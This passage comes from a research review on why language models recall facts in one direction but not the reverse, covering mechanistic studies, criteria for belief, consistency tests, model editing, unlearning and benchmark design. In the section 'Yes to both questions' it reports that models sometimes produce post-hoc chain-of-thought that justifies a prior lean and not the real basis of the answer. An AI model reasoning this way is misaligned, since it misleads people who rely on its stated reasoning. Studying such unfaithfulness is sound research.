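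Accuracy also fell as names got longer. It was near 100% when each "name" was a one-token number, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names, which agrees with Wang and Sun's results. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. It was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

### Why the bridge can work in one layer

The paper also proves that identity statements can produce reversal in a one-layer transformer. The proof uses a known tendency of gradient descent: when a network multiplies two trained matrices, training favors solutions that fit the data and whose product has a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be small when the matrix's rows repeat a few patterns.

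The table shows a simplified case with one couple. It lists the score the model gives each answer when it reads each name. Training fixes the scores of 0 and 1, and x is the score needed to answer the reverse question.

| Training data | Alice → Alice | Alice → Bob | Bob → Bob | Bob → Alice | Nuclear norm, for x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward fact only | 0 | 1 | 0 | x | 1 + x |
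| Forward fact and identity statements | 1 | 1 | 1 | x | √(4 + (1 − x)²) |

With the forward fact alone, the norm is smallest when x is 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse. Adding the identity statements moves the minimum to x = 1, so gradient descent learns the missing score even though no training example requires it.

Reading "Bob" now raises the scores of both Alice and Bob, so the relation word must determine which scores higher. In the proof, the vector for "wife" is the exact negative of the one for "husband". Training on "husband" favors Bob over Alice, so "wife" favors Alice.

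The proof therefore assumes that the model already treats the two words as converses. It also fixes the attention so that the name and the relation count equally, gives every entity a vector unrelated to the others, and requires the training problem to have a single best solution. The proof shows that next-token prediction doesn't make reversal impossible, but it doesn't cover long names or the copying errors that limited the larger model.

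### One stored fact or two?

A model that answers in both directions might store each fact once, or twice, with one copy for each direction. To find out which, Coda-Forno and colleagues studied models that had learned to reverse facts through masked training. They compared activity in the feed-forward layers on forward and reverse questions, at the point where the model produces the missing name.

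The measure was cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If both directions of a relation drew on one stored fact, their vectors should be closer together than the vectors for different facts. The average distance between the two directions, over 20 facts, was still large. In the models that saw the text on both sides of a gap, a fact was about as far from its reverse as from an unrelated fact.

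Even if the vectors for a fact and its converse are far apart, the same step might lead from one to the other for every fact. To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the vector for the reverse fact from the vector for the forward fact, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish this difference from the difference between two separate facts. In the models given an incomplete copy of the sentence before the complete one, the classifier couldn't distinguish a reversal from a step to an unrelated fact. In the models given the text on both sides of the gap, it mostly confused reversals with steps to another fact about the same source.

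Both tests suggest that the models had added a second entry, like the extra term in the matrix W. But the classifier could detect only linear patterns, and Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that a more complicated mapping might connect the two directions. The vectors also come from just before the model writes "glon" in one case and "femp" in the other, so they would probably differ even if an earlier layer had read a single shared fact.

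Coda-Forno and colleagues also acknowledge that a model with two entries can behave exactly like one that understands the relation. On this view, whether a model has one entry or two is a question about how it works rather than what it can do.

### Heads that count upwards

When items have an order, a model can store each item's position and work out its neighbors instead of storing each pair. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found attention heads that work like this. The same head can turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" and "one" into "two". They counted a head as a successor head if, for more than half of their test words, it favored the next item over every other item in the sequence. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion weights.

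These heads read, in part, an item's position in its sequence, which the model represents in a similar way for numbers, months and days. In Pythia-1.4B, the researchers altered this position in the vector for "fifth" so that the head treated the word like "seventh" and favored "eighth". Moving an item to a later position worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months, but moving it to an earlier one worked much less well.

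The reason was that the head gave higher scores to items later in the sequence than to earlier ones, which Gould and colleagues call "a clear bias against decrementation". The features they isolated for an item's position showed no such bias, so it seems to come from how the head uses its input. They acknowledge that the head must also use other information about numbers that those features leave out.

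The head therefore helps the model get from "Monday" to "Tuesday" but helps little in the other direction. The model may still be able to name the day before Tuesday using other parts of the network, since the definition of a successor head covers only the next item.

### To the right and to the left

A similar bias affects text in the prompt. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The researchers gave each model strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits and asked for the character just before or just after a given one. All the models did better with the character after. The gap remained when the researchers removed the instructions and let the models infer the task from examples, so words such as "right" and "left" did not cause it.

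Two arrangements of attention heads can solve these tasks. Both begin with a head that copies information about each character to the position after it. In the string "K 7 B", the position of 7 then also holds K, and the position of B also holds 7. If the prompt asks about 7, the model can do one of two things:

- To find the next character, an induction head looks for the position that holds 7 as its previous character, and copies the character there, B.
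- To find the previous character, an anti-induction head looks for the position of 7 itself, and copies the previous character it holds, K.

The two circuits are equally simple, and Veitsman and colleagues predict from theory that transformers should learn both tasks equally well, so the network's design doesn't explain the gap. The researchers suggest that induction is more useful on ordinary text, so pretraining makes induction heads stronger and more common, but they did not analyze the pretraining text itself.

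To check that the heads cause the behavior, the researchers disabled each kind while models copied strings forwards or backwards. Forward copying collapsed without induction heads, and backward copying collapsed without anti-induction heads. In each case, copying in the other direction hardly changed. Fine-tuning a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights on backward copying strengthened its anti-induction heads and largely closed the gap between the two directions. The fine-tuned model was accurate even on strings up to twice as long as those it was trained on.

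This makes the bias very different from the failure to recall facts in reverse. Practice with some strings taught the model to go backwards through others, because all the information was in the prompt and one rule worked for every string. In Allen-Zhu and Li's models, practice with some reverse questions did not carry over to others. A weak anti-induction circuit may help to explain why models find the previous sentence less reliably than the next one even when the passage is in the prompt, but it can't explain why they fail to retrieve the name Daphne Barrington from their weights.

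The bias can affect practical tasks. Veitsman and colleagues gave Llama 3 models a list of changes to a piece of software, from newest to oldest. The models could repeat the changes almost perfectly in that order, but were less accurate in the opposite order.

### When a model compares positions

A model that represents when each event happened can compare the two times, so it needs no separate circuits for "before" and "after". *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models* (Primus and Widmer, 2026) reports signs of this in three models that answer questions about sound recordings, such as whether footsteps occur before or after a vacuum cleaner.

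Each model was first given two recordings with the same sounds in opposite orders, and internal representations were moved from one run to the other. In the middle layers, replacing only the representations of the sounds' names shifted the answer substantially towards the answer for the other recording. Replacing those of the words "before or after" had almost no effect. The representation of each sound's name evidently included a rough time for that sound.

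These times formed a curved path from early to late, and a sound's place on it depended more on its relative position in the recording than on its time in seconds. Primus and Widmer then moved the representation of one event along the path. Moving it towards the late end made "after" more probable, and moving it towards the early end made "before" more probable. When a model's original answer was the opposite of the one they were trying to produce, the answer flipped in 82% of cases for AF-Next, 84% for MOSS-Audio and 71% for Qwen3-Omni.

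A successor head has a preferred direction, but with this representation the network can move either way from a single stored position and produce the answer for either relation.

The position is only approximate. Primus and Widmer could read an event's time from it with an average error of about 3.5 to 4 seconds in a 30-second recording, and changing it did not reliably change the exact starting time a model reported. The recordings were also part of the prompt, so these results don't show whether models store the dates of historical events in their weights in a form they can compare as easily. Some models could date events but not order them, which suggests that not all models do.

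## Does a model that answers in one direction believe the fact?

A fine-tuned GPT-3 could name an invented composer when asked who wrote a piece of music, but could not name the piece when asked about the composer. Whether it believed the fact depends on the criteria for belief. Researchers have proposed several, and a model that can recall a fact in only one direction meets some of them better than others.

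### Criteria for belief

One approach, which *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) calls interpretationist, looks only at behavior. On this approach, a system has a belief if attributing it helps predict what the system will do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the same approach, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, but warns that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. A one-way fact only partly meets this standard. If we attribute the belief about the composer to GPT-3, we predict its answers about the music correctly but not its answers about the composer.

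Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, tested small models, with about 100 million weights, for more specific properties, such as consistency between reworded questions and between logically related statements. On one set of questions, the models gave the same answer to both wordings 69.5% of the time. When they were right about a statement such as "A viper is a vertebrate", they were also right about a consequence, such as "A viper has a brain", 85.6% of the time. But when they rejected the consequence, they rejected the original statement only 16.5% of the time, although the rule linking the two requires it. Hase and colleagues conclude that belief is a matter of degree, and that these models had belief-like qualities to a limited extent.

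Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model instead. Researchers can't pay a model to reveal what it believes, as economists can with people, but they can read and alter its representations. Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether a model internally represents statements as true or false, and they propose four criteria for calling such a representation a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

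| Criterion | What it requires | How a one-way fact does |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model is mostly right about things it should know | Meets it in the trained direction |
| Coherence | Equivalent statements get the same verdict, and contradictory ones don't both pass | Depends on whether the model accepts the converse when it reads it |
| Uniformity | The mark works the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers | One fact can't settle this |
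| Use | The mark guides what the model writes | Meets it only for some questions |

Coherence applies to complete statements. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup". A model reading either sentence is given both names. It might accept the converse even if it could never produce the missing name, just as models often recognise an answer they can't recall. Failure to recall the missing name is therefore mainly a failure of use. It becomes a failure of coherence if the model also rejects the written converse.

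### Coherence conditions for an ordering

For any ordering, a model should give a fact and its converse equal probability, a condition that He and colleagues state for all relations. It should also not affirm both that A comes before B and that B comes before A.

P(yes to "Is X before Y?") = P(yes to "Is Y after X?")

P(yes to "Is X larger than Y?") + P(yes to "Is Y larger than X?") ≤ 1

If X and Y can't be the same size, the model's probabilities of answering yes to "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" should add up to exactly 1. These differ from the probabilities of the sentences as text, because people may write "more dangerous" more often than "less dangerous" without believing one comparison more than the other.

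Suppose a model gives these answers about femp and glon:

| Question | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| Are femp more dangerous than glon? | 0.90 |
| Are glon less dangerous than femp? | 0.60 |
| Are glon more dangerous than femp? | 0.35 |

The first two questions mean the same thing, so their probabilities should be equal, but they differ by 0.30. The probabilities for the first and third should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.25.

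Decision theorists often illustrate such errors with bets. Someone who treats these probabilities as fair prices for tickets that pay $1 if the answer is yes would accept buying a ticket on the first question for $0.90 and selling one on the second for $0.60. Both tickets pay out in the same circumstances, so they would lose $0.30 whatever femp and glon are like. If they instead bought tickets on the first and third questions, they would pay $1.25 and get back at most $1.

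We can check these conditions without knowing which animal is more dangerous. But a model can satisfy them while being wrong about everything, so Herrmann and Levinstein don't accept coherence alone as evidence of belief.

### Silence and contradiction

A model may output that femp are more dangerous than glon but answer "I don't know" when asked what is more dangerous than glon. Its answers are then incomplete but consistent. They would contradict each other if it instead answered that glon are more dangerous than femp.

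A wrong name doesn't always contradict what the model says in the other direction. Suppose a model says that femp are more dangerous than glon, but answers "zax" when asked what is more dangerous than glon. It may be inventing a fact, but femp and zax could both be more dangerous than glon. If it names the wrong composer for a piece with only one, its two answers do conflict. Reversal accuracy counts all such responses as failures, so a score near zero doesn't show how often a model contradicts itself.

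A model's probabilities can be incoherent even when its answers don't contradict each other. A model that gives a fact a probability of 0.90 and its converse 0.50 breaks the first condition. But if it answers only when the probability is fairly high, it will affirm the fact and give no answer about the converse.

### Yes to both questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for outright contradictions. They tested 15 leading models from six developers, plus one model without chatbot training, on 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" The questions compared things such as film release dates and the locations of places. In each pair, the correct answer was yes to one question and no to the other. The models answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step before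 each answer.

The researchers counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, such as which book is longer, the model's answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question with lower accuracy was the one where this lean pointed to the wrong answer.

For example, suppose a model answers yes to 56% of the questions about book length. For one pair of books, it answers yes ten times out of ten when yes is correct, and eight times out of ten when no is correct, so its accuracy is 100% on one question and 20% on the other. The pair counts because the errors are towards yes, the answer the model favours overall. If the model had favoured no overall, the same answers would not have counted, so the published rates leave out some contradictions.

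| Model | Share of pairs counted |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short thinking budget | 0.04% |

The rate for GPT-4o-mini stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% when the researchers varied the randomness of its word choice. The lowest rates are less certain. An earlier version of the study included more ambiguous questions and reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the final data is still ambiguous, more than enough to account for the few pairs counted for the best models.

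The reasoning often looked plausible in both directions. When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense, and again answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%.

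In other cases, the models changed the facts, for example by giving the same film different release dates. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that this might be a problem of recall, since changing the order of the names could lead a model to recall different dates. But recall problems can't explain the pairs in which a model kept its facts and changed only its argument. These pairs made up 18% of the total in the typical model with enough pairs to analyze.

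Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that models lean towards an answer before they reason, then produce reasoning to justify it. Even a modest lean can lead a model to answer yes to both questions. Suppose it would otherwise do so with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. If a preference for yes adds 0.15 to each, they become 0.70 and 0.60, and yes becomes the more likely answer to each question. The researchers found traces of this preference in the models' representations before the reasoning began. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) provides further evidence from other tasks. Removing the written reasoning changed the answer no more than 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Substituting incorrect reasoning changed answers more often, so the written reasoning can still affect the answer.

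Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes declined to answer when it had little time to think, then contradicted itself when it had more. With a short thinking budget, it gave no clear answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions, often because it said it lacked information. With the longest budget, this fell to 6.5%, but the model contradicted itself slightly more often. In about 80% of the question pairs where it did so, it had declined to answer at least once with the short budget.

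### Later tests of consistency

The closest independent follow-up, *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025), uses different questions. This group is different from the Lin and colleagues who ran the multiple-choice experiments. Lin, Tao and colleagues gave 12 models sets of 20 dated items and asked about every pair in both orders. They then looked for the single timeline that best fitted each model's answers and counted the answers that conflicted with it. The score is this count divided by 190, the number of pairs, so a model that always answered "before" would score 100%.

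DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1% and 10% on the three sets, and GPT-4o between 1% and 14%. Qwen3-30B scored at least 60% on all three. Training a model to reason did not guarantee consistency, since o4-mini did worse than GPT-4o on every set. The score also counts circles, such as A before B, B before C and C before A, so it doesn't isolate failures with the converse. Some errors had a simpler cause: when Lin, Tao and colleagues asked about places in the United States, many models had trouble comparing negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°.

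Models can be inconsistent even when there is no fact to recall. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) asked models which of two items they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. The answers were more consistent than random guesses, but the order still affected them.

The newest models in the studies by Arcuschin and Lin date from 2025. Among the 2026 models in Sakhawat and colleagues' test of stories, contradictions between "before" and "after" were very rare in one model but common in two others.

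Arcuschin and colleagues suggest penalizing models during training for giving the same answer to both questions. That could make the answers consistent without making them correct.

### Correcting a fact

Model editing changes a particular fact in a model's weights without retraining the whole model. If the model had a single belief about the fact, a successful edit should also change the converse. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, tested this with false facts. For example, they edited a model to say that Paris is the capital of England, then asked it for the capital of England. They used only cases in which the model knew the original answer to the reverse question, here London, before the edit.

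The table shows results for LLaMA-3 8B. In the last column, the question names both entities, as in "Is Paris the capital of England?"

| Editing method | Forward question | Reverse question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4% | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| ROME, which edits a feed-forward layer | 98.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| AlphaEdit, a more recent method | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| WISE, which adds a separate memory | 98.6% | 4.1% | 41.2% |
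| New fact and examples in the prompt | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

Every method taught the model the new fact in the forward direction, but the methods that stored the fact in the model almost never changed its answer to the reverse question. Most of these methods did not even make the new answer more probable, and the old answer stayed about as probable as before. After one edit, a model completed "Hoagy Carmichael is the songwriter of" with "Tainted Love", but when asked who wrote "Tainted Love", it still named Ed Cobb, the real songwriter.

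The edited model will name Paris as England's capital in one direction and London in the other. This is worse than giving no answer, because the two answers can't both be right, as they could be for a song with two writers. Putting the new fact in the prompt helped, though most of the remaining errors were still the old answer.

Correcting a model takes more than adding one converse. Suppose Reed replaces Cole as head of a company, and the model is edited to answer "Reed" when asked "Who runs the company?" It may still fail to answer "What does Reed run?" and may still name the company when asked "What does Cole run?" A full correction has to update all three answers, and testing only the edited question will miss errors in the other two.

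*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between having a fact available and being able to reach it from a particular question. It proposes an editing method that works from both sides of the same statement. Diffusion models need this too, because even though they can predict in either direction, an edit made from one name may not take effect when the question starts from the other.

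### Removing a fact

Developers may also want a model to forget things such as private or copyrighted information. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) used only direct questions to train models to forget facts from Wikidata, then tested the models on reworded and inverse questions. The score is 1 minus the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, so a higher score means more forgetting.

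| Model and method | Direct | Reworded | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before removal | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| After negative preference optimization | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| After NEDS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B, before removal | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| After NEDS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the correct answer less probable. After this training, Mistral answered almost no direct questions correctly but did slightly better than before on inverse questions. Like learning, forgetting carried over to new wordings much more easily than to the other direction.

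Dahal and colleagues propose NEDS, which also trains the model to preserve related facts. It removed more of the inverse answers, but far from all of them. In Mistral, negative preference optimization did better on inverse questions, scoring 0.73, so the size of the gap depends on both the method and the model.

If a developer removes the fact of where someone works from a model at that person's request, the model may stop answering "Where does this person work?" but still name them when asked who works at the company. That answer doesn't prove that the model stored the converse separately. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) shows that a removed fact can sometimes be inferred from related ones. After a model had forgotten that an architecture firm created Brookfield Place in Toronto, other facts linking the firm to the building's owner still suggested the answer.

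A model that fails to state a fact may still have stored it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) distinguishes erasing knowledge from suppressing it, and reports that a little further training can restore what a model seemed to have forgotten.

### No single belief, or one that is hard to reach?

A model that answers in only one direction may have separate dispositions to answer particular questions rather than a single belief about the fact. Evidence that the two directions are stored separately supports this reading, as does how easily an edit can change one answer without changing the other. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for something similar, writing that a model that tracks the truth piecemeal has beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation.

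On the other reading, the model has one belief but has trouble recalling it when asked some questions. People often fail to recall a name they know, and we don't usually conclude that they never believed the fact. Models can recognise answers that they can't recall, and they can produce many of these answers when they have time to think. An interpretationist could reasonably attribute the belief to a model that always answers correctly after thinking, even if its immediate answers are poor. But a model can also find the answer by checking candidates in the forward direction, and then its success doesn't show that its answers in the two directions draw on the same stored fact.

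Editing offers a better test because Xu and colleagues used only reverse questions that the model could already answer, such as "What is the capital of England?" If an edit had given the model a single new belief, that Paris is the capital of England, the model should have answered Paris, or at least given Paris a higher probability. With most methods, neither happened. The edited models usually rejected the new fact even when the question named both entities, so the failure wasn't limited to recall.

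Someone who thinks the model has a single belief could reply that the edit did not change it. Perhaps the model still believes that London is the capital of England, and the edit only forces the answer "England" when the prompt mentions Paris. This is plausible for methods that alter a few layers to produce a chosen output, but less so for ordinary fine-tuning, which showed the same failure.

Some language models do link a fact to its converse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained models on a dataset of related facts and found that some developed a bilinear structure, in which, roughly, each relation acts as a matrix linking the vectors of two entities. Editing one fact in these models also changed its converse and other facts that depended on it. Models without the structure could not reverse facts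 and became inconsistent after editing. Models with the structure are much better described as having a single belief, because changing one answer also changes the others that should go with it.

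## How can a test tell a missing converse from poor reasoning?

*Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) asks models for the capital of Lombardy and which Italian region has Milan as its capital. Suppose a model answers "Milan" to the first question but is marked wrong on the second. It may be unable to retrieve Lombardy from its weights when given Milan. It may not know that "has as its capital" and "is the capital of" are converses, which would be a failure of reasoning. It may also have misread the question, declined to answer, or given a correct answer that the scoring program rejected. Researchers can't tell which cause is responsible from this result alone, so they have to change one condition at a time and see which change corrects it.

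### Building a fair test

Researchers should ask both the forward and the reverse question about every fact, with at least two wordings for each, because a change of wording alone can lower a model's score. He, Wei and colleagues trained the diffusion model LLaDA on questions of the form "Whose parent is B?", and it scored 83% on them. It scored only 20% on "Who is B's child?", which gives the same name and has the same answer. It scored 10–14% on questions that gave the child, A, and asked for B, but the change of direction may not explain that whole fall of about 70 points.

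The next step is to put the same fact in the prompt and repeat the reverse question. If the model now succeeds, it understood the question and could use the fact in that direction, so its earlier failure was probably in learning or retrieving the fact. The prompt should also mention two relatives of the person asked about, so that the model can't reliably succeed by copying the nearest name. For example, after reading "Ann is the mother of Ben, and Ben is the father of Cara", a model that only looks for a name near Ben could pick either Ann or Cara when asked "Who is Ben's mother?"

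The test should also measure recall and recognition separately by asking each question with and without a list of options. Success with the list suggests that the weights contain useful information, although the model may have found the answer by checking each option in the forward direction.

Each version should then run with thinking off and on. If the model gives the reverse answer only with thinking on, its weights probably held enough information to find it. If the model still fails with the fact in its prompt and a large thinking budget, poor reasoning becomes a much better explanation.

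Researchers should vary the order of the names and options, because some models seem to rely on list order when sequencing events. For comparisons, they should also use both relation words, such as "more" and "less", since Shafiei and colleagues found that either word in a prompt can pull answers towards it. A model that always answers yes will get "Is X larger than Y?" right whenever X is larger, but it will get only half the questions right if the test also includes "Is Y larger than X?"

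Together, the results narrow down the cause:

| Forward question | Reverse question | Reverse question, fact in the prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right | The model can't retrieve the fact from the target |
| right | wrong | wrong | It doesn't apply the converse, or misreads the question |
| wrong | wrong | right | It hasn't learned the fact, or can't retrieve it from either end |
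| right | right | right | It can answer in both directions, but may have learned each one separately |

A similar check works for longer inferences. If A came before B and B came before C, then A came before C. When a model gets the last relation wrong, it may have failed to combine the first two, or it may have had one of them wrong. In their test of stories, Sakhawat and colleagues looked for errors where the model had correctly given two other relations that together settled the answer. Counting missing answers as errors, these made up 4.4% of DeepSeek's errors on events at least two sentences apart, and a smaller share for the other models. Most errors therefore came from reading the story or filling in the table, not from combining relations.

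### Other causes of a gap

A person has few parents but may have many children, so a scoring program that accepts only the famous child will reject other correct answers. To avoid this, researchers can accept every true answer or choose only facts with one answer in each direction. Calderon and colleagues used a model with access to Google Search to look for questions with more than one answer, and dropped a fact if any of its questions failed a check.

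The reverse question also has to use the proper converse. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out, a test that only swaps the two names may reward a model for reversing a relation when it shouldn't.

The form of the answer matters too, because names are easier to match exactly than descriptions. The same training can even succeed or fail depending on which part of a name the test asks for. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, models trained on biographies reversed word by word could give a person's last name but not the full name.

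Formatting errors can also look like reasoning errors. When Sakhawat and colleagues recovered the readable parts of table rows that their scoring program had discarded, they could score 84% of DeepSeek's answers instead of 60%, and the recovered answers were about as accurate as the rest.

If one name is much more famous than the other, its fame may hide or exaggerate a gap in accuracy between the two directions. Tom Cruise is easier to guess as an answer than Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but his name is also a better starting point for recall. Choosing pairs of equally well-known names reduces the problem, and invented names largely avoid it.

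A model may also decline to answer questions about private people. Jiang and colleagues count unattempted questions separately from wrong answers, which makes such refusals easier to detect.

If a model's training text stated a fact both ways, the model may remember the correct reverse answer rather than infer it. Researchers can rule this out only by testing facts that the model has seen in just one order, such as those about the invented celebrities that Lin and colleagues used.

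### Four measures

Suppose researchers ask a model one forward and one reverse question about each of 1,000 facts, with these invented results:

| | Reverse right | Reverse wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward right | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Forward wrong | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

Four measures describe different parts of this table:

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
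|---|---|---|---|
| Forward accuracy | Share of all facts with a correct forward answer | 800 ÷ 1,000 | 80% |
| Reverse accuracy | Share of all facts with a correct reverse answer | 650 ÷ 1,000 | 65% |
| Reverse accuracy among facts known forward | Share of facts with a correct forward answer that also have a correct reverse answer | 560 ÷ 800 | 70% |
| Consistent pairs | Share of facts with both answers right or both wrong | (560 + 110) ÷ 1,000 | 67% |

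Reverse accuracy counts as reversal accuracy, in the sense used in the training experiments, only if the model learned every fact in the forward order alone.

The third measure leaves out facts the model may never have learned. It is most useful when compared with the result for the other 200 facts, where the model got 90 reverse questions (45%) right. Success in one direction therefore makes success in the other more likely, but far from certain.

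The share of consistent pairs can mislead on its own, because a model that gets every question wrong scores 100%, even if its wrong answers contradict each other. Researchers should therefore also report the share of facts with both answers right, which is 56% here.

The size of the gap between forward and reverse accuracy depends on which facts are counted. Across all 1,000 facts, the model scores 80% forward and 65% in reverse, a gap of 15 points. Keeping only the 800 facts it answered correctly in the forward direction raises forward accuracy to 100% by construction and reverse accuracy to 70%. This doubles the gap to 30 points, although the model's answers are the same. Keeping only the 650 facts with a correct reverse answer would instead give 100% in reverse and 86% forward, so the forward questions would seem harder.

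The test of GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents included only facts for which the model had answered the forward question correctly. This would have produced some gap in accuracy even if the forward and reverse questions had been equally hard. Reporting results for all the facts avoids this bias. If researchers must select facts, they can use one forward question to select them and a differently worded one to measure forward accuracy, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

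### Benchmarks with reversed questions

Jiang and colleagues' benchmark covers nine languages and includes 642 question–answer pairs with reversed relations, 452 about general knowledge and 190 about local subjects. The general questions come from Wikipedia articles that exist in many languages, and the local ones from articles that exist in only one. The researchers take the facts for which a model gets at least one direction right and measure the fraction for which it gets both right. The published formula has this fraction upside down, apparently by mistake. For the invented table, the result would be 560 ÷ 890, or 63%.

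Models did much better on this measure with general facts than with local ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models remember general facts more robustly, which training text covers more thoroughly. But the measure also rises with accuracy. If the two answers were independent, a model with 90% accuracy in each direction would score 82%, and one with 38% accuracy would score 23%. GPT-4o scored about 90 overall on general questions and 38 on local ones, so we would expect a large difference on this measure even if direction had no effect.

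*Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026) puts the fact in the prompt. Each of its 5,457 examples contains a sentence about two entities, such as Niels Bohr and his son Aage. The model is asked for the relation from one entity to the other and chooses between the correct relation, its converse and an unrelated one. It then answers again with the entities swapped. The researchers also replace the names with synthetic ones or with XXX and YYY to check whether familiarity with the names matters.

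They tested five small open models. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives each relation equal weight.

| Source of sentences | Names | First to second entity | Second to first entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FewRel | real | 35.0 | 54.1 |
| FewRel | XXX and YYY | 34.5 | 45.8 |
| TekGen | real | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| TekGen | XXX and YYY | 59.9 | 47.0 |

All the differences between directions are statistically significant except the one for TekGen with real names. A gap remains when the names are hidden, so memorized facts about particular people can't fully explain it.

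However, some answers in the benchmark's answer key are doubtful. For the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr, it expects "child", presumably because Aage is Niels's child. But some prompts also define "child" to mean that the first entity *has* the second as a child. By that definition, the answer should be "father", so a model that follows the instructions gets no credit. There are 988 examples of this relation. Without definitions, two of the models scored below 3 on FewRel in both directions, far worse than guessing should do. They may have applied the labels the other way round or failed to answer in the expected format. A full question such as "Whose son is Aage?" would avoid the ambiguity.

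Mathematics benchmarks reverse a calculation instead of a relation. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) hides one number in a problem, supplies the original answer and asks for the hidden number. For example, "How many eggs are in 4 boxes of 6?" might become "If 4 equal boxes hold 24 eggs, how many are in each?" Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the problems and checked that each had a single answer that the text didn't give away. *CogMath* (2025) uses a similar backward question as one of its tests of whether a model has understood a problem.

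Zhao and colleagues tested 20 open models, ten times on each problem. These are some of their results, with accuracy on the original problems followed by accuracy on the reversed ones:

| Model | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | AgentCoMa (arithmetic and common sense) | AIME 2025 (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.1% → 41.4% | 15.2% → 14.2% | 0.4% → 11.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 57.4% → 42.9% | 32.4% → 24.9% | 0.4% → 7.5% |
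| Gemma 3 27B | 95.0% → 96.1% | 59.8% → 56.1% | 16.4% → 43.6% |
| Nemotron 32B | 93.2% → 89.0% | 71.3% → 43.8% | 20.0% → 13.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.1% → 84.7% | 74.9% → 61.9% | 32.1% → 22.9% |

Reversal lowered some scores and raised others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the large gains on AIME are partly due to the benchmark's small size and the models' low starting scores. The hidden numbers may also be easier to guess than the original AIME answers, which can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

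Similar average scores can hide many changes on individual problems. On another benchmark, MATH-500, several models failed some problems that they had solved in the original form and solved others that they had failed. Models from the same family tended to fail the same previously solved problems, so these failures were not just random errors.

A fall in these scores is not evidence of a missing converse, because the prompt contains every fact the model needs. The model may find the new calculation harder, or it may have memorised the answer to the original problem. In one case, a model correctly reached −1, then kept reasoning and changed its answer to 20, the original answer. Models repeated the original answer on only 1.4% of the rewritten GSM8K problems, compared with 1.8% in a benchmark that mostly changes the numbers. The rate rose to 5.7% when the researchers added the new question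 without rewriting the problem, but those prompts still contained the original question, so some models may have answered that instead.

### The limits of a score in one direction

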